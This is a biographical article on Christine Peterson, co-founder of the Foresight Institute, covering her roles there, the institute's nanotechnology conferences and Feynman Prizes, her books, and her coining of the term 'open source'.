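# Christine Peterson: Co-founder and President of the Foresight Institute

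## Education, the founding of the Foresight Institute and the posts she has held

Christine L. Peterson is an American writer and lecturer on emerging technologies who founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 with the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The institute, a nonprofit in California, set out to prepare the public for nanotechnology. Today it also makes grants and holds events in artificial intelligence (AI), longevity, neurotechnology and space. Peterson has held most of its senior posts, and in November 2026 Foresight Institute's *About* listed her as interim president. Outside nanotechnology, she is best known for proposing the term "open source software" in 1998.

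Most published details about Peterson's early life come from her or from organisations she has worked with, and they include few dates.

### Education and the L5 Society

Peterson, an engineer's daughter, grew up in upstate New York. She took a bachelor's degree in chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson* and the National Space Society's *Christine Peterson Biography*. She did not much enjoy earning it. Nicole Weinstock interviewed her for the magazine of Alcor (2017), an organisation that stores people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Peterson recalled looking into economics, philosophy, history, law and medicine before deciding to finish the chemistry degree. She joked that laboratory work was like cooking, and said "I wasn't very good at it." She went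 into the semiconductor industry instead. According to Tech Insider's *Biography* (1997), she worked as an engineer and product manager on Route 128, the highway around Boston where many electronics firms had plants.

As a student, Peterson met Drexler and learned about his first ideas for building things molecule by molecule. Those ideas had made him more favourable to cryonics, because a machine able to repair tissue at the molecular level might undo the damage of freezing. Peterson, then nineteen, found the reasoning sound. She told Weinstock that everything is new at that age, so she skipped the emotional reaction that many people have to cryonics. She joined Alcor, which offers cryonics, in the mid-1980s. She married Drexler, though the marriage later ended.

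Peterson first became an activist in the L5 Society, which campaigned for permanent human settlements in space and was named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could hold its position with little effort. She served as the society's secretary and as its chapters coordinator, the officer for its local branches. The National Space Society, which grew out of the L5 Society, calls her "a major player" there but gives no dates for either post. According to the 1997 biography, she joined the cause because she hoped that developing space would help solve environmental problems on Earth. That year she was still on the National Space Society's board and worked with its Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group.

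### Molecular nanotechnology and *Engines of Creation*

Peterson gave one of her plainest accounts of molecular nanotechnology to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 April 2003. She explained that chemists can already put every atom where they want it, but only in molecules, while engineers can make large and complex objects but cannot control single atoms. Molecular nanotechnology would make products of any size with each atom in a chosen place. She asked the committee to picture factories at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), with conveyor belts and robotic arms that bring molecular parts together and bond them.

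In 1986, Drexler called the machine that would do the work an "assembler". To build a small diamond gear, an assembler would take a reactive fragment holding a few carbon atoms, bring it to the half-built gear at the position and angle specified in the design, let the bond form, and go back for the next fragment. Repeating this cycle enough times would produce a gear with every atom in place, and a different list of positions would produce a different object. The positioning has to be very accurate. According to Foresight Institute's *1989*, the design Drexler outlined at the institute's first conference in 1989 had a positioning error with a standard deviation below 0.04 nanometres. That is about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond.

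Nobody has built such a machine. Peterson showed the House committee a drawing of a differential gear that showed its individual atoms and told the members, "We can't build this now". She called molecular manufacturing controversial and asked Congress to fund a basic feasibility review in which proponents and critics would argue before unbiased physicists. In the same year, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in a published debate with Drexler that assemblers could not work.

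Most people who use the word "nanotechnology" now mean any science or engineering at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, most of which involves no machines that place atoms. Peterson told Weinstock that Foresight's narrower meaning was the first to catch on, and that the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative broadened it around 2000. The Foresight Institute's own history of its first thirty years casts doubt on part of this account. In November 1987 a British trade journal was already reporting on funding in Britain for "nanotechnology" in a similarly broad sense, covering dimensions or tolerances of 0.1 to 100 nanometres, and Foresight was already defending its narrower one.

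Drexler set out the case for assemblers in his 1986 popular science book, *Engines of Creation*. It starts from the idea that the arrangement of atoms makes the difference between sand and a computer chip, or between healthy and diseased tissue. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated things, so such machines are possible. In a 1981 technical paper, Drexler had proposed a way to make artificial ones by redesigning proteins to hold reactive molecules in exact positions, then using the resulting devices to build better ones over several generations.

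Drexler held that commercial and military competition would push technology to the limits set by physical law. He argued that nobody could forecast the date, cost or path, but that someone who studied the physics carefully could predict much about where technology would end up. This part of the book is the most open to challenge, because it depends on the relevant physics being well understood, as Drexler thought it was, and on somebody finding a workable way to engineer the technology.

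Drexler's book also discusses AI, because the power to place atoms is of little use without knowing which arrangements are worth making. He expected machine intelligence to automate scientific inquiry and engineering design, and he left open whether such machines would be conscious. He thought that with both technologies people could reach space cheaply, repair cells from within and postpone ageing for as long as they liked. The institute's later interest in AI therefore comes partly from the book that prompted its founding.

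The dangers follow from the same premises. Drexler considered accidents, deliberate abuse, arms races and oppressive governments with new instruments of control. He also described the "gray goo" problem, in which tiny self-copying machines spread like an indestructible microbe and destroy what they meet. He thought national bans would not help, because they would only drive the work underground or abroad. Instead, he proposed sealed laboratories for risky experiments and assemblers that could make only approved products. A large consortium would develop the core technology openly, so that no country need suspect another of preparing weapons. Factual disputes would go to "fact forums", hearings with due process and impartial but knowledgeable juries.

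Drexler later replaced his idea of swarming assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which he considered more efficient and safer. By then, according to Foresight's own history, the idea of gray goo had made many scientists unwilling to take him seriously.

### The founding

If nobody could stop the technology, much depended on who developed it, how openly, and how well the public understood it beforehand, so Drexler's circle had reason to want more than a book. Peterson told Weinstock that she had underwritten *Engines of Creation* while working in semiconductors. "We realized that just one book wasn't enough", she recalled. She and Drexler incorporated the institute before publication and printed its postal address at the back of the book, expecting excited readers to write in. The account of her financial support and the order of events is her own. Foresight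 Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) mentions hundreds of letters asking for information or offering ideas.

Later statements of the institute's purpose vary a little. Peterson told Congress that she and Drexler had meant to maximise the benefits and minimise the problems of advanced nanotechnology, whereas in press releases from 2004 onward the stated purpose is to educate the public about a little-known science. The 1988 newsletter, which is closer to the founding, has a vaguer motto, "Preparing for future technologies".

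The Foresight Institute's anniversary film, *40 Years of Foresight*, describes the founding group as interested in molecular nanotechnology, machine intelligence, radical life extension and brain-computer interfaces. The 1988 newsletter supports most of this, with items on nanomachine design and a talk about life extension, and a notice of an article on AI in the next issue. Its contents list has nothing on brain-computer interfaces, which are part of the institute's present programmes. The newsletter also devotes much space to hypertext publishing, which the film's summary omits.

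Accounts differ on the number of founders. The institute now names two co-founders, Peterson and Drexler, and describes James C. Bennett as a "founding board member." Some writers count Bennett as a founder too, because he served with Peterson and Drexler on the three-member board of directors shown in the 1988 newsletter. He was still a director in November 2026.

The newsletter also shows how the founders divided the work. Drexler was president and the public voice of the technical ideas. That spring he had taught a ten-week course on nanotechnology at Stanford to about fifty students. Peterson was secretary-treasurer and edited the newsletter. She also wrote its lead article, which proposed a "BioArchive" of frozen tissue from endangered species that later technology might use to restore them. The idea came from a passage in *Engines of Creation*, and Peterson worked on the practical side.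 She argued that collectors need not sort or identify anything, since future machines could do that. A helicopter could drag a rake through the rainforest canopy, and someone could freeze the leaf fragments. She answered the objection that the scheme would draw money and urgency away from protecting habitats by arguing that it would cost very little by comparison, and that people would relax only to the extent that they were sure it would work. She admitted that the project was "still in the idea stage" and asked for a volunteer to lead it.

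### Her posts at the institute

Drexler was president in October 1988. By December 1989 he was signing himself chairman, and it is unclear who was president over the next few years. Peterson was executive director in the later 1990s. The 1997 biography gives her that title and describes her job as forecasting the effects of new technologies, advising companies from start-ups to the Fortune 100, and running conferences and events. The Foresight Institute was still using the title when it announced a lunch talk she was to give in Palo Alto on 24 November 1998.

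She was president by the time she testified to Congress in April 2003, so she took the post at some point in the preceding four and a half years. She had left it by 3 August 2004, when the Foresight Institute (2004) appointed Scott Mize, who had co-founded a company that developed nanoscale imaging instruments. The announcement calls Peterson "former President" and names her vice president, responsible for public policy, legislative issues and education. She explained the change as a step in the institute's growth, which large donations had made possible.

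Mize stayed about sixteen months. Forman (2005) reported in *Foresight appoints new president* that Mize was returning to the for-profit sector and that Marc Lurie, an intellectual property lawyer who had run a software company, would succeed him. Peterson was by then vice president of policy and research. In June 2007, after what she called "a lengthy search", the institute appointed Pearl Chin, a materials scientist and management consultant, as president (Foresight Institute, *Dr. Pearl Chin named Foresight President*, 2007). Peterson remained vice president.

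She may have filled in as president during one of these changes. SVOD's *Christine Peterson*, an undated biography, describes her as "Founder and President of Foresight Nanotech Institute", a name the organisation used only from 2005 to 2009. She could have filled in during the long search before Chin's appointment or in the period before Chin's successor was appointed. But both appointment notices describe Peterson as a former president who would stay on as vice president, so any time she spent in charge would have been short or informal.

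That successor was J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote on nanotechnology, AI and machine ethics. The institute announced his appointment in *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President*, dated 11 February 2009. Peterson, who kept the vice presidency, said his expertise would let the institute cover a wider range of technologies. Hall was still president at the time of the institute's conference in early 2010.

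Peterson then returned to the presidency, though no announcement fixes the date. The evidence is an undated World Transformed biography that calls her "co-founder and President of Foresight Institute". It must be later than the SVOD biography, because it uses the institute's restored name and describes her work on a California nanotechnology task force in the past tense, where SVOD uses the present. Her second presidency therefore came after Hall's. It had ended by 2016, when the institute appointed Julia Bossmann to succeed an interim president, Steven Burgess. Burgess was president again in 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence* (2017). At the end of that year, Weinstock described Peterson as a board member who also led workshops.

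Allison Duettmann, who trained in philosophy and public policy and joined the staff in 2015, later became president and chief executive. During those years Peterson was a senior figure in the organisation. Live Forever Club's *Christine Peterson* lists her as a senior fellow, and Foresight Institute's *Christine L. Peterson* still gave her title as "Co-Founder & Past President" in September 2026.

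The description "longtime president" therefore fits her poorly. Eight other people held the title between 1988 and 2026, including Drexler while the institute was getting started and Duettmann while it was expanding into AI. The House hearing provides the only firm date for Peterson's presidency before 2026. Her first known term lasted at most from late 1998 to the summer of 2004, and her second at most from 2010 to 2016. She was an officer for much longer, serving as secretary-treasurer, executive director, president or vice president at every date on record from 1988 to 2009.

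Duettmann's term ended in October 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, and she moved to the board of directors. By November Peterson was interim president. Foresight's entries for the two women don't give a reason for the change. The three jobs the institute was advertising at the time did not include the presidency.

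## The Foresight conferences, the Senior Associates and the Feynman Prizes

For most of her first two decades at the Foresight Institute, Peterson's job was to bring people together. Her SVOD biography credits her with directing the institute's conferences on molecular nanotechnology "for many years", organising its Feynman Prizes and chairing its Vision Weekends. The biography is promotional and gives few dates, but the institute's newsletters and announcements support parts of it.

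### The first conference, October 1989

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, announced the meeting to an internet discussion group in July 1989. In *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (1989), Merkle described an invitation-only weekend at Stanford University for about 150 people, mostly scientists and technologists from fields leading toward nanotechnology, with some policymakers and people from industry. The Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area ten days before the opening, and according to the Foresight Institute, the organisers had to move most of the sessions to the Garden Court Hotel in Palo Alto.

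The conference ran from 27 to 29 October, with participants from three continents. Nobody yet worked in "nanotechnology" as Foresight meant it, so the speakers came from neighbouring fields. Tracy Handel of the chemical company Du Pont presented a protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Drexler's plan began with such proteins. John Foster of IBM showed images of atoms and explained how to pin single molecules to a surface, which suggested another route, building with the tip of a microscope. Federico Capasso of AT&T Bell Labs spoke on transistors a few nanometres across. Bill Joy, head of research at Sun Microsystems, asked what anyone could do with a trillion processors and said he had trouble picturing it.

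The organisers also gave part of the programme to social consequences. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990) lists sixteen talks after Drexler's introduction, five of them on effects or policy. Greg Fahy, an organ preservation researcher at the American Red Cross, discussed medicine and longer lives. The political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly. Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and the economist Gordon Tullock on the economic effects. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer at Dartmouth College, argued for open research over classified research, as Drexler had in *Engines of Creation*. A panel discussion on consequences followed. In 1989 there was little laboratory work on molecular machines to report, and according to MIT Technology Review, more than half of the talks dealt with policy,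 the theory of computation and similar subjects.

Drexler chaired the conference and presented his assembler design. In the December 1989 newsletter, he thanked Peterson for organising and coordinating the event and Merkle for recruiting speakers and sponsors, according to the Foresight Institute's notes on that issue. The two men therefore contributed more to the scientific programme than Peterson did. Drexler's signature as "chairman" probably referred to the conference, because the next newsletter still called him the institute's president.

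Michael Ward of Du Pont called it the "most well organized meeting" he had attended. Ward was a speaker, his employer had helped to pay for the event, and his praise appeared in a newsletter that Peterson edited. But participants also praised the organisation in their evaluation forms, along with the mix of disciplines, and one wrote that the meeting had "legitimized, for me, the field of nanotechnology". Others complained about the price, the rooms and the view of the screen from the side seats. The organisers were hardly to blame for some of these problems, since they had lost their venue ten days before the meeting.

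*Science News* listed the conference among its top eight technology stories of the year, and MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992. Technical criticism was slower to appear. In 1990, *Whole Earth Review* printed *Nanotechnology Critique*, a four-part exchange in which the journalist Simson Garfinkel challenged the technical basis of nanotechnology and Drexler answered. Steven Levy contributed a report on the conference. In his introduction, Kevin Kelly wrote that public critiques of whether the proposed science could be done had been "nonexistent".

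### The later conferences

The second conference met in Palo Alto on 7–9 November 1991 under the theme "Toward Molecular Control", as the institute announced in *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991). It was again by invitation only, and its main purpose was to help leading researchers find collaborators outside their own fields. In November 1992 the institute held its First General Conference on Nanotechnology for a different audience of entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors.

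After that the institute held technical conferences for researchers and separate, smaller gatherings for its supporters. According to the Foresight Institute's history of its first thirty years, seventeen more technical conferences followed between October 1993 and February 2014. In 1993, and often over the next decade, the organisers held a day of tutorials before the talks so that a chemist, for example, could learn enough computer science to follow them. The announcement *1995 Nanotechnology Conference* (1995) invited scientists and engineers "interested in learning about the field", a much broader invitation than the one in 1989.

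Outside academics shared the scientific leadership in at least some years. Jan Hoh of Johns Hopkins University and Donald Brenner of North Carolina State University co-chaired the eighth conference, which the Foresight Institute (2000) held in Bethesda, Maryland. So Peterson's "directing" of the series probably meant running it for the institute, while others were responsible for the science.

Peterson chaired the 1st Conference on Advanced Nanotechnology, which covered research, applications and policy and was planned for 22–24 October 2004 near Washington, D.C. In Foresight Institute's *Experts to explore advanced nanotechnology at new conference* (2004), she called it the first conference "to focus on molecular machine systems and advanced nanotechnology". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's own meetings, which had been about molecular nanotechnology since 1989. The announcement,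 dated 15 July 2004, names her as president, so she gave up the post less than three weeks before Mize's appointment.

### The *Scientific American* dispute

The fourth technical conference, held in Palo Alto on 9–11 November 1995, led to the institute's best-known dispute with the press. In April 1996 *Scientific American* published "Waiting for Breakthroughs", a sceptical article by Gary Stix about the conference and the work behind it. The institute objected that Stix had questioned molecular nanotechnology without offering any technical criticism. It published a response, and a long debate followed on the web.

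The institute came to see the episode as a demonstration of Drexler's older idea that a good hypertext system would let readers see which arguments had survived criticism. In June 1995 he called for changes that would make the Web suitable for technical disputes of this kind. One proposal was "back links" from a page to the pages that cite it, so that anyone reading a claim could find the replies. Peterson contributed to this work and was one of four people who reported on "web enhancement" to the institute's supporters in May 1997.

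Foresight had a fair point about technical criticism. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* analyzed molecular manufacturing using physics and chemistry, and a critic who thought the technology impossible could have looked for the error in it. But a journalist may also reasonably ask what a field has built. Ten years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody had built an assembler, and the lack of a refutation did not show that one was feasible. Foresight had been touchy about *Scientific American* before. After the magazine covered the 1989 conference, the institute told its members that the writer "did his best to include criticisms" but that nanotechnology "emerged unscathed".

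### The Senior Associates

The Senior Associates were Foresight's steadiest supporters. *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering* (Peterson, 1997) lists the terms as a contribution of at least $250 a year for five years. The gatherings were also open to Senior Associates of two related organisations, including the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which worked on the technical side.

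In return, members could attend small annual meetings, the Gatherings, which were meant to give them information and contacts for their own technical, academic or business plans. They paid a separate fee to attend, which was $95 in 1997 and by 1999 was $215 for early booking and $265 otherwise, with most meals included. Members also had a password-protected website by then. *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994) reports that more than 70 Senior Associates came to the Gathering of 21 October 1994. They heard a day of talks by Drexler, Merkle and others, and some stayed for several days of informal discussion before and after it.

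In November 1995 the institute gave its members the job of putting all of Foresight's material on nanotechnology online, starting a database and analysing fiction on the subject. They were also to discuss routes to the technology, as well as computer security, which the institute considered important for developing nanotechnology safely.

The institute had held these meetings in the autumn alongside the technical conference, but members asked it to separate the two. The first spring Gathering, in May 1997, was planned as a minor event until the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky agreed to speak. Peterson tried to guess his topic but wrote that "with Marvin, one never knows". She told members to bring software, favourite books, a swimsuit and, if they wanted a new job, a résumé.

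Peterson opened the Saturday session and later gave a talk on "Radical High-tech Environmentalism". On Sunday she and her co-author, Gayle Pergamit, closed the meeting with a session on what to do next. In between, members heard about nanotechnology start-ups, computer modelling at NASA, life extension and "technolibertarianism".

Journalists could attend the technical conferences free and publish what they heard there, but to attend a Gathering they had to join as Senior Associates, pay the fee and keep what they heard off the record. The Foresight Institute acknowledged that this modified its policy of openness. The rule let people talk freely about unfinished ideas and new companies, but it also means that most of what outsiders know about the Gatherings comes from the institute or from people who liked them enough to pay to attend.

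### From Gatherings to Vision Weekends

For the weekend of 21–23 May 1999, Foresight planned a much larger meeting of 200 people. Participants would use the DesignShop, a structured group process that Peterson and Pergamit had written a book about. The invitation, Foresight Institute's *"Group Genius" Weekend* (1999), promised no "podium-based talking heads". The venue was a centre in Palo Alto built for such sessions. Anyone who was not yet a Senior Associate had to sign up as one to register, according to the Foresight Institute (1999), so the event also recruited donors.

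The institute had speakers again in September, when it invited 80 people to a hotel on San Francisco Bay for a weekend about openness in technology. The Foresight Institute's *Openness in the Realms of "Stuff" and Bits* (1999) listed Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, and Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, among the confirmed guests. The format was loose, and the institute warned that the audience often knew more than the speaker.

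The subjects soon went well beyond nanotechnology. The theme in May 2000 was "Confronting Singularity", the singularity being a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Peter Voss led a session on the risks of runaway AI. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) states that he asked participants to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. Such a system could redesign itself and might then change its own goals.

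The institute adopted the name "Vision Weekend" gradually. In *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003), Foresight Institute also called the event its "Annual Senior Associates Gathering", and it has since filed some of the 1999 meetings under Vision Weekends. At members' request, the 2003 programme left at least half the time for discussion. KurzweilAI (2003), a technology news site, offered its readers a $100 discount and listed Peterson among the speakers, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. One question for the weekend was how to respond to calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology.

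Only Senior Associates could normally attend Vision Weekends until 2007, when the institute made an exception. That November's meeting, at Yahoo's headquarters, had room for 200 and was an "unconference", meaning that participants set the programme themselves. KurzweilAI's *Foresight Unconference breaks new ground* (2007) reported that Yahoo's hospitality let the institute cut the price to $99. Sessions ranged from molecular assembly to AI, energy and life extension. Vision Weekends began under the Senior Associates scheme and have outlasted it. The Foresight Institute scheduled one in San Francisco for 13–15 November 2026.

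### The Feynman Prizes

The Feynman Prizes grew out of the 1992 general conference. Foresight named them after the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 had proposed using small machines to build things atom by atom. Two members, Marc Arnold and Ted Kaehler, paid for the first prize in 1993. It went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, for computer models of a "hydrogen abstraction tool", a molecular tip that would pull one hydrogen atom off a surface and leave a reactive spot where the next piece could bond. In 1995 the prize went to Nadrian Seeman of New York University, who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA.

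Since 1997 the institute has given two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment. According to her own biography, Peterson organised them for many years. The judges are mostly former winners and other academics. Some winners have been close to the institute, including Merkle, who shared the theory prize in 1998.

On its home page, the Foresight Institute now claims a record of "supporting Nobel Laureates decades before their acclaim". The claim refers to two Feynman Prize winners. David Baker shared the 2004 theory prize with Brian Kuhlman for software that designs proteins, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Fraser Stoddart won the 2007 experimental prize and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, both for work on molecular machines.

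Baker is the better example, since the institute honoured him twenty years before his Nobel and for closely related work. Stoddart's gap was nine years, so "decades" fits only Baker. "Supporting" is also too strong, because both men received the Feynman Prize for research they had already done, and the dates do not show that it helped either of them to do more. The institute has given about sixty prizes to more than eighty people, two of whom later won a Nobel. That is a respectable record for a small organisation, though a panel that picks accomplished scientists every year can expect a few such successes.

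The Foresight Institute (2025) repeated its claim about anticipating laureates in the same announcement that gave the 2025 experimental prize to Ben Feringa. Feringa had shared the Nobel for molecular machines with Stoddart and Jean-Pierre Sauvage nine years earlier, in 2016. Foresight had recognised one of the three chemists before that Nobel.

The Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a robotic arm and a computing device at the nanometre scale, each to a set specification. Arnold and James Von Ehr, who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex, put up most of the money. Freitas and Merkle (2004) date the prize to November 1995 in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and according to a Foresight Institute photograph caption, the two donors founded it at that year's Gathering. The institute's own history, however, gives the date as 1996.

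*Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996) summarises the prize's rules for an internet discussion group. The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres wide, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and position things to within 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The computing device must add two eight-digit binary numbers and fit inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. A team has to make 32 copies of each device, so a single lucky success would not qualify.

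Foresight hoped at the time to raise the prize to $1 million. At the October 1996 Gathering, it asked members to write on their badges the year they thought someone would win, according to Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996). The prize is still $250,000, and nobody has claimed it.

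## Her co-written books and the term "open source"

### *Unbounding the Future*

Peterson co-wrote *Unbounding the Future* (1991) with Drexler and Pergamit. The book describes molecular nanotechnology, and the world it might bring, for readers with no technical background. Drexler and Peterson shared the main credit, and the title page adds "with Gayle Pergamit". According to the Kirkus review of the book, Peterson and Pergamit had already collaborated on *Engines of Creation*, which fits Peterson's own account of having supported the earlier book.

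The book explores what would happen if molecular manufacturing replaced modern industry, largely through scenarios, which are short stories set after the technology has arrived. The first chapter, *Looking Forward*, has ten of them in the Foresight Institute's online text. Peterson and her co-authors called scenarios tools for thinking and said that no one knew what would really happen.

The foreword is by Stewart Brand, who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog* and advised both Foresight and large companies. He explained that corporate planners write stories about very different futures, then look for strategies that would work in most of them. The ten stories in the first chapter follow this method only in part. They differ in subject, but the technology works in all of them, so they don't help with planning for a future where it comes late or never.

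The longest medical story is about Sue Miller, who sees her doctor about a hoarse throat. She inhales an aerosol and coughs into a cup. Five minutes after the sample goes into a "cell analyzer", the doctor diagnoses throat cancer. The machine then matches the cells to one of 16,314 known molecular markers of malignancy. The doctor has it prepare molecular machines that attack cells with that marker, tests them on the sample, and gives Sue a throat spray and an injection.

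The authors said this story took account of the facts then known, but they did not present it as a forecast. Earlier promises of a cure had assumed that cancer was one disease with one weak point, whereas Sue's doctor treats her particular kind. But the story depends on markers that healthy cells lack, and many cancers have no such marker. Doctors now treat some blood cancers with a patient's own immune cells, engineered to attack a chosen marker. This treatment also kills healthy cells that carry the marker. It resembles Sue's cure in principle, though it came from biotechnology, which the authors expected nanotechnology to replace.

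The environmental stories are just as hopeful. Scouts find an old spill of toxic chemicals with probes on their walking sticks and register a claim to clean it up. Solar cells are tough enough to pave roads, and their surplus power breaks down 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, enough to return the air to its 1800 composition in another twenty years. The arithmetic is loose, since twenty years at that rate would remove 100 billion tons, and the air in 1991 already held more than 500 billion tons above the 1800 level. Forests and oceans would have to absorb the rest.

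In another story, scientists from "BioArchive" return the extinct Caribbean monk seal to the sea. Peterson had used that name in 1988 for her proposed store of frozen tissue, and it is the clearest trace of her own ideas in the chapter.

Only one of the ten stories is about abuse. After a trade dispute, Singapore secretly builds about a billion tons of automated weapons, which appear off coasts around the world and make the country a military superpower. The authors said that fear of harm had motivated them as much as hope, but they only outlined the dangers because they did not want to draw up blueprints for misuse and thought people would manage the change better if they knew what they wanted from it. That is a fair reason to leave out weapon designs, but it doesn't explain why they gave the political side of the danger so little room in the opening chapter.

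The book's expectations about computers have held up best. In one story, a desktop machine with a thousand times the power of an early 1990s supercomputer lies in a recycling bin behind a village school near the Congo River. Good desktop machines have reached roughly that speed, though they are not yet disposable. Solar power has also become cheap. Conventional factories produced the computers and solar panels, without molecular manufacturing. Carbon dioxide is still rising, nobody sells a cure for the common cold, and the Caribbean monk seal is still extinct. The book gave no date for the breakthrough but called it "not a matter for some future generation, but for our own". In 2017 Peterson and two other co-authors still put advanced nanotechnology "decades in the future".

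Publishers Weekly called *Unbounding the Future* a "premature sequel" to *Engines of Creation*. Its reviewer thought the book's purpose was sound, but found most of the scenarios that fill two-thirds of it "cloying". A 1992 review from FEE, a free-market foundation, was more welcoming and compared the possible effects of nanotechnology to those of the computer revolution. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a technical work on the subject, the first known use of the word "nanomedicine" was in *Unbounding the Future*.

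### *Leaping the Abyss*

The first book led to the second. Someone emailed Peterson and Pergamit to say that a management seminar called a DesignShop was using *Unbounding the Future* to get people thinking about change. They telephoned MG Taylor, the company that ran the seminar, attended an event, and suggested that the company write a book. MG Taylor suggested that they write it instead. They planned to spend a month on the book, but it took two years. Pergamit and Peterson (1997) present the resulting book, *Leaping the Abyss*, as an introduction to the DesignShop method, with examples of its success.

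A DesignShop brings together some thirty to eighty people, including managers and outsiders such as customers, for three days. It has three stages, Scan, Focus and Act. Pergamit and Peterson explain that most organisations skip the first, hurry through the second and spend nearly all their effort on the third, whereas a DesignShop reverses these proportions.

Scan begins with each person writing answers to a few questions on a large wall panel. Everyone works at once, so the usual leaders can't set the tone by talking first. After about twenty minutes, people explain their panels to one another in pairs, then groups of about five discuss where they agree. Facilitators record everything. For the rest of Scan, participants explore unfamiliar subjects and avoid applying them to their own problem.

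In Focus, they redefine the problem several times and try to break each proposed solution. One exercise for the consulting firm Ernst & Young was to design a consulting practice with a third of the people it seemed to need. In Act, teams turn the surviving ideas into tasks with deadlines.

The best example in the book comes from the Arnold Engineering Development Center, an Air Force test site in Tennessee. A bitter strike around Christmas 1990 had left managers and union members at odds, and people had slashed tyres and wrecked offices. The commander, Colonel William Rutley, put both sides into a DesignShop and stayed away. The two sides discussed the centre's future before the dispute. Late on the second day, the labour leader demanded that management admit it had forced the union into a corner. The management leader admitted it and promised never to do it again.

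Participants had kept saying they needed to bury the hatchet, so overnight the staff arranged a funeral for an actual hatchet, with a handmade coffin, black-robed mourners and a eulogy. The union president and a manager drove the first nails into the coffin, everyone else added one, and they buried it on the site. Rutley reported that the two sides settled their next contract six months early.

That early settlement is the strongest evidence in the story, because someone could check it. But there was no comparison group, and one of the managers said the union president and others on both sides already wanted to make peace. Other evidence in the book is weaker. Pergamit and Peterson retell a facilitator's story about a consumer products company whose staff filled the walls with product ideas. The facilitator counted only those that at least 80 per cent of participants thought easily achievable,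 and announced "a billion dollars of easily achievable business". The story describes the company's president smashing a wall of toy bricks that stood for the obstacles, but gives no sales figures.

The pressure on participants could be considerable. At one insurance group, the chief executive falsely announced on video that Mitsubishi had bought the company. Many of the staff believed him, and some turned pale. When clients objected to such exercises, the facilitators replied that leaving parts out had given worse results. The book's examples can't show which parts mattered, and its authors admit that perhaps nobody knows why each part helps.

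### The naming of open source software

In late 1997, a group met weekly at Foresight's office in Los Altos, California, to discuss computer security. The institute expected both nanotechnology and AI to depend on reliable software, and the group thought that "free software", whose source code anyone may read, change and share, could be more secure. Peterson (2018) recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that the name confused newcomers, who assumed "free" referred to price. Someone then had to explain that it meant "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", which diverted the discussion from software to the price of beer.

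The matter became urgent when Netscape decided to release the source code of its web browser. Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of free software, arrived on 2 February 1998 to work with the company and met the group at Foresight that night. Over the next few days Peterson thought of the term "open source software" and tried it on others. Drexler, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the Linux programmer Todd Anderson liked it, but a friend in public relations thought people had overused the word "open". Peterson agreed with him in theory but had no better term.

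Peterson, who was not a programmer and had, in her words, "low status in this group", did not announce the term herself. At a strategy meeting at VA Research, a company that sold Linux computers, Anderson used it while talking about something else. Nobody reacted, but a few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing. When the group discussed names near the end of the meeting, Anderson argued for "open source" and Raymond backed him. Only about a tenth of Peterson's notes from the meeting concern the name.

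Raymond then promoted the term "open source" to the press, the publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted it to business, and both tried to persuade programmers to use it. O'Reilly's company and Netscape were using the term by late February. In April O'Reilly held a meeting of leading developers, who debated the term for about eight minutes and accepted it.

Peterson wrote her account in January 2006, eight years after the events, and published it in 2018. Raymond commented below the article that it matched his memory "in every respect", and that he had recognised the phrase as the winner almost at once but had let the others reach the same view themselves. His support matters because he had originally published a history that placed Peterson at the meeting without crediting her with the term. He corrected it after Anderson told him the full story.

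The date is less certain. Open Source Initiative (2006), a history by the organisation that Raymond and the programmer Bruce Perens founded to promote the term, puts the naming session on 3 February 1998, while Peterson's account puts it on 5 February. Her date fits the sequence of events better, since she thought of the phrase between the meeting on 2 February and the one at VA Research. The Open Source Initiative also places the software executive Michael Tiemann at the naming session, whereas Peterson remembers him at Foresight's office on 2 February, so its history may have merged the two meetings. However, her article is inconsistent, since the introduction she added in 2018 gives 3 February as the anniversary.

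Foresight Institute's *1998*, an anniversary page from 2026, adds a third date for the origin of "open source". Its last lines place the origin in 1997, although the rest of the page describes the events of February 1998. In 1997 the group was only discussing the need for a new name.

Accounts of the motive also differ. The Open Source Initiative says that participants in the strategy session wanted a label without the philosophical and political associations of "free software". Peterson says that nobody at Foresight's meetings raised political objections and that clarity was the only concern. Both may be right, because Raymond was planning a marketing campaign and liked the phrase partly for being "ideologically neutral". Some supporters of free software regret that neutrality. One reader replied to Peterson that "open" conveys the freedom to see the code but loses the larger message about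 liberty.

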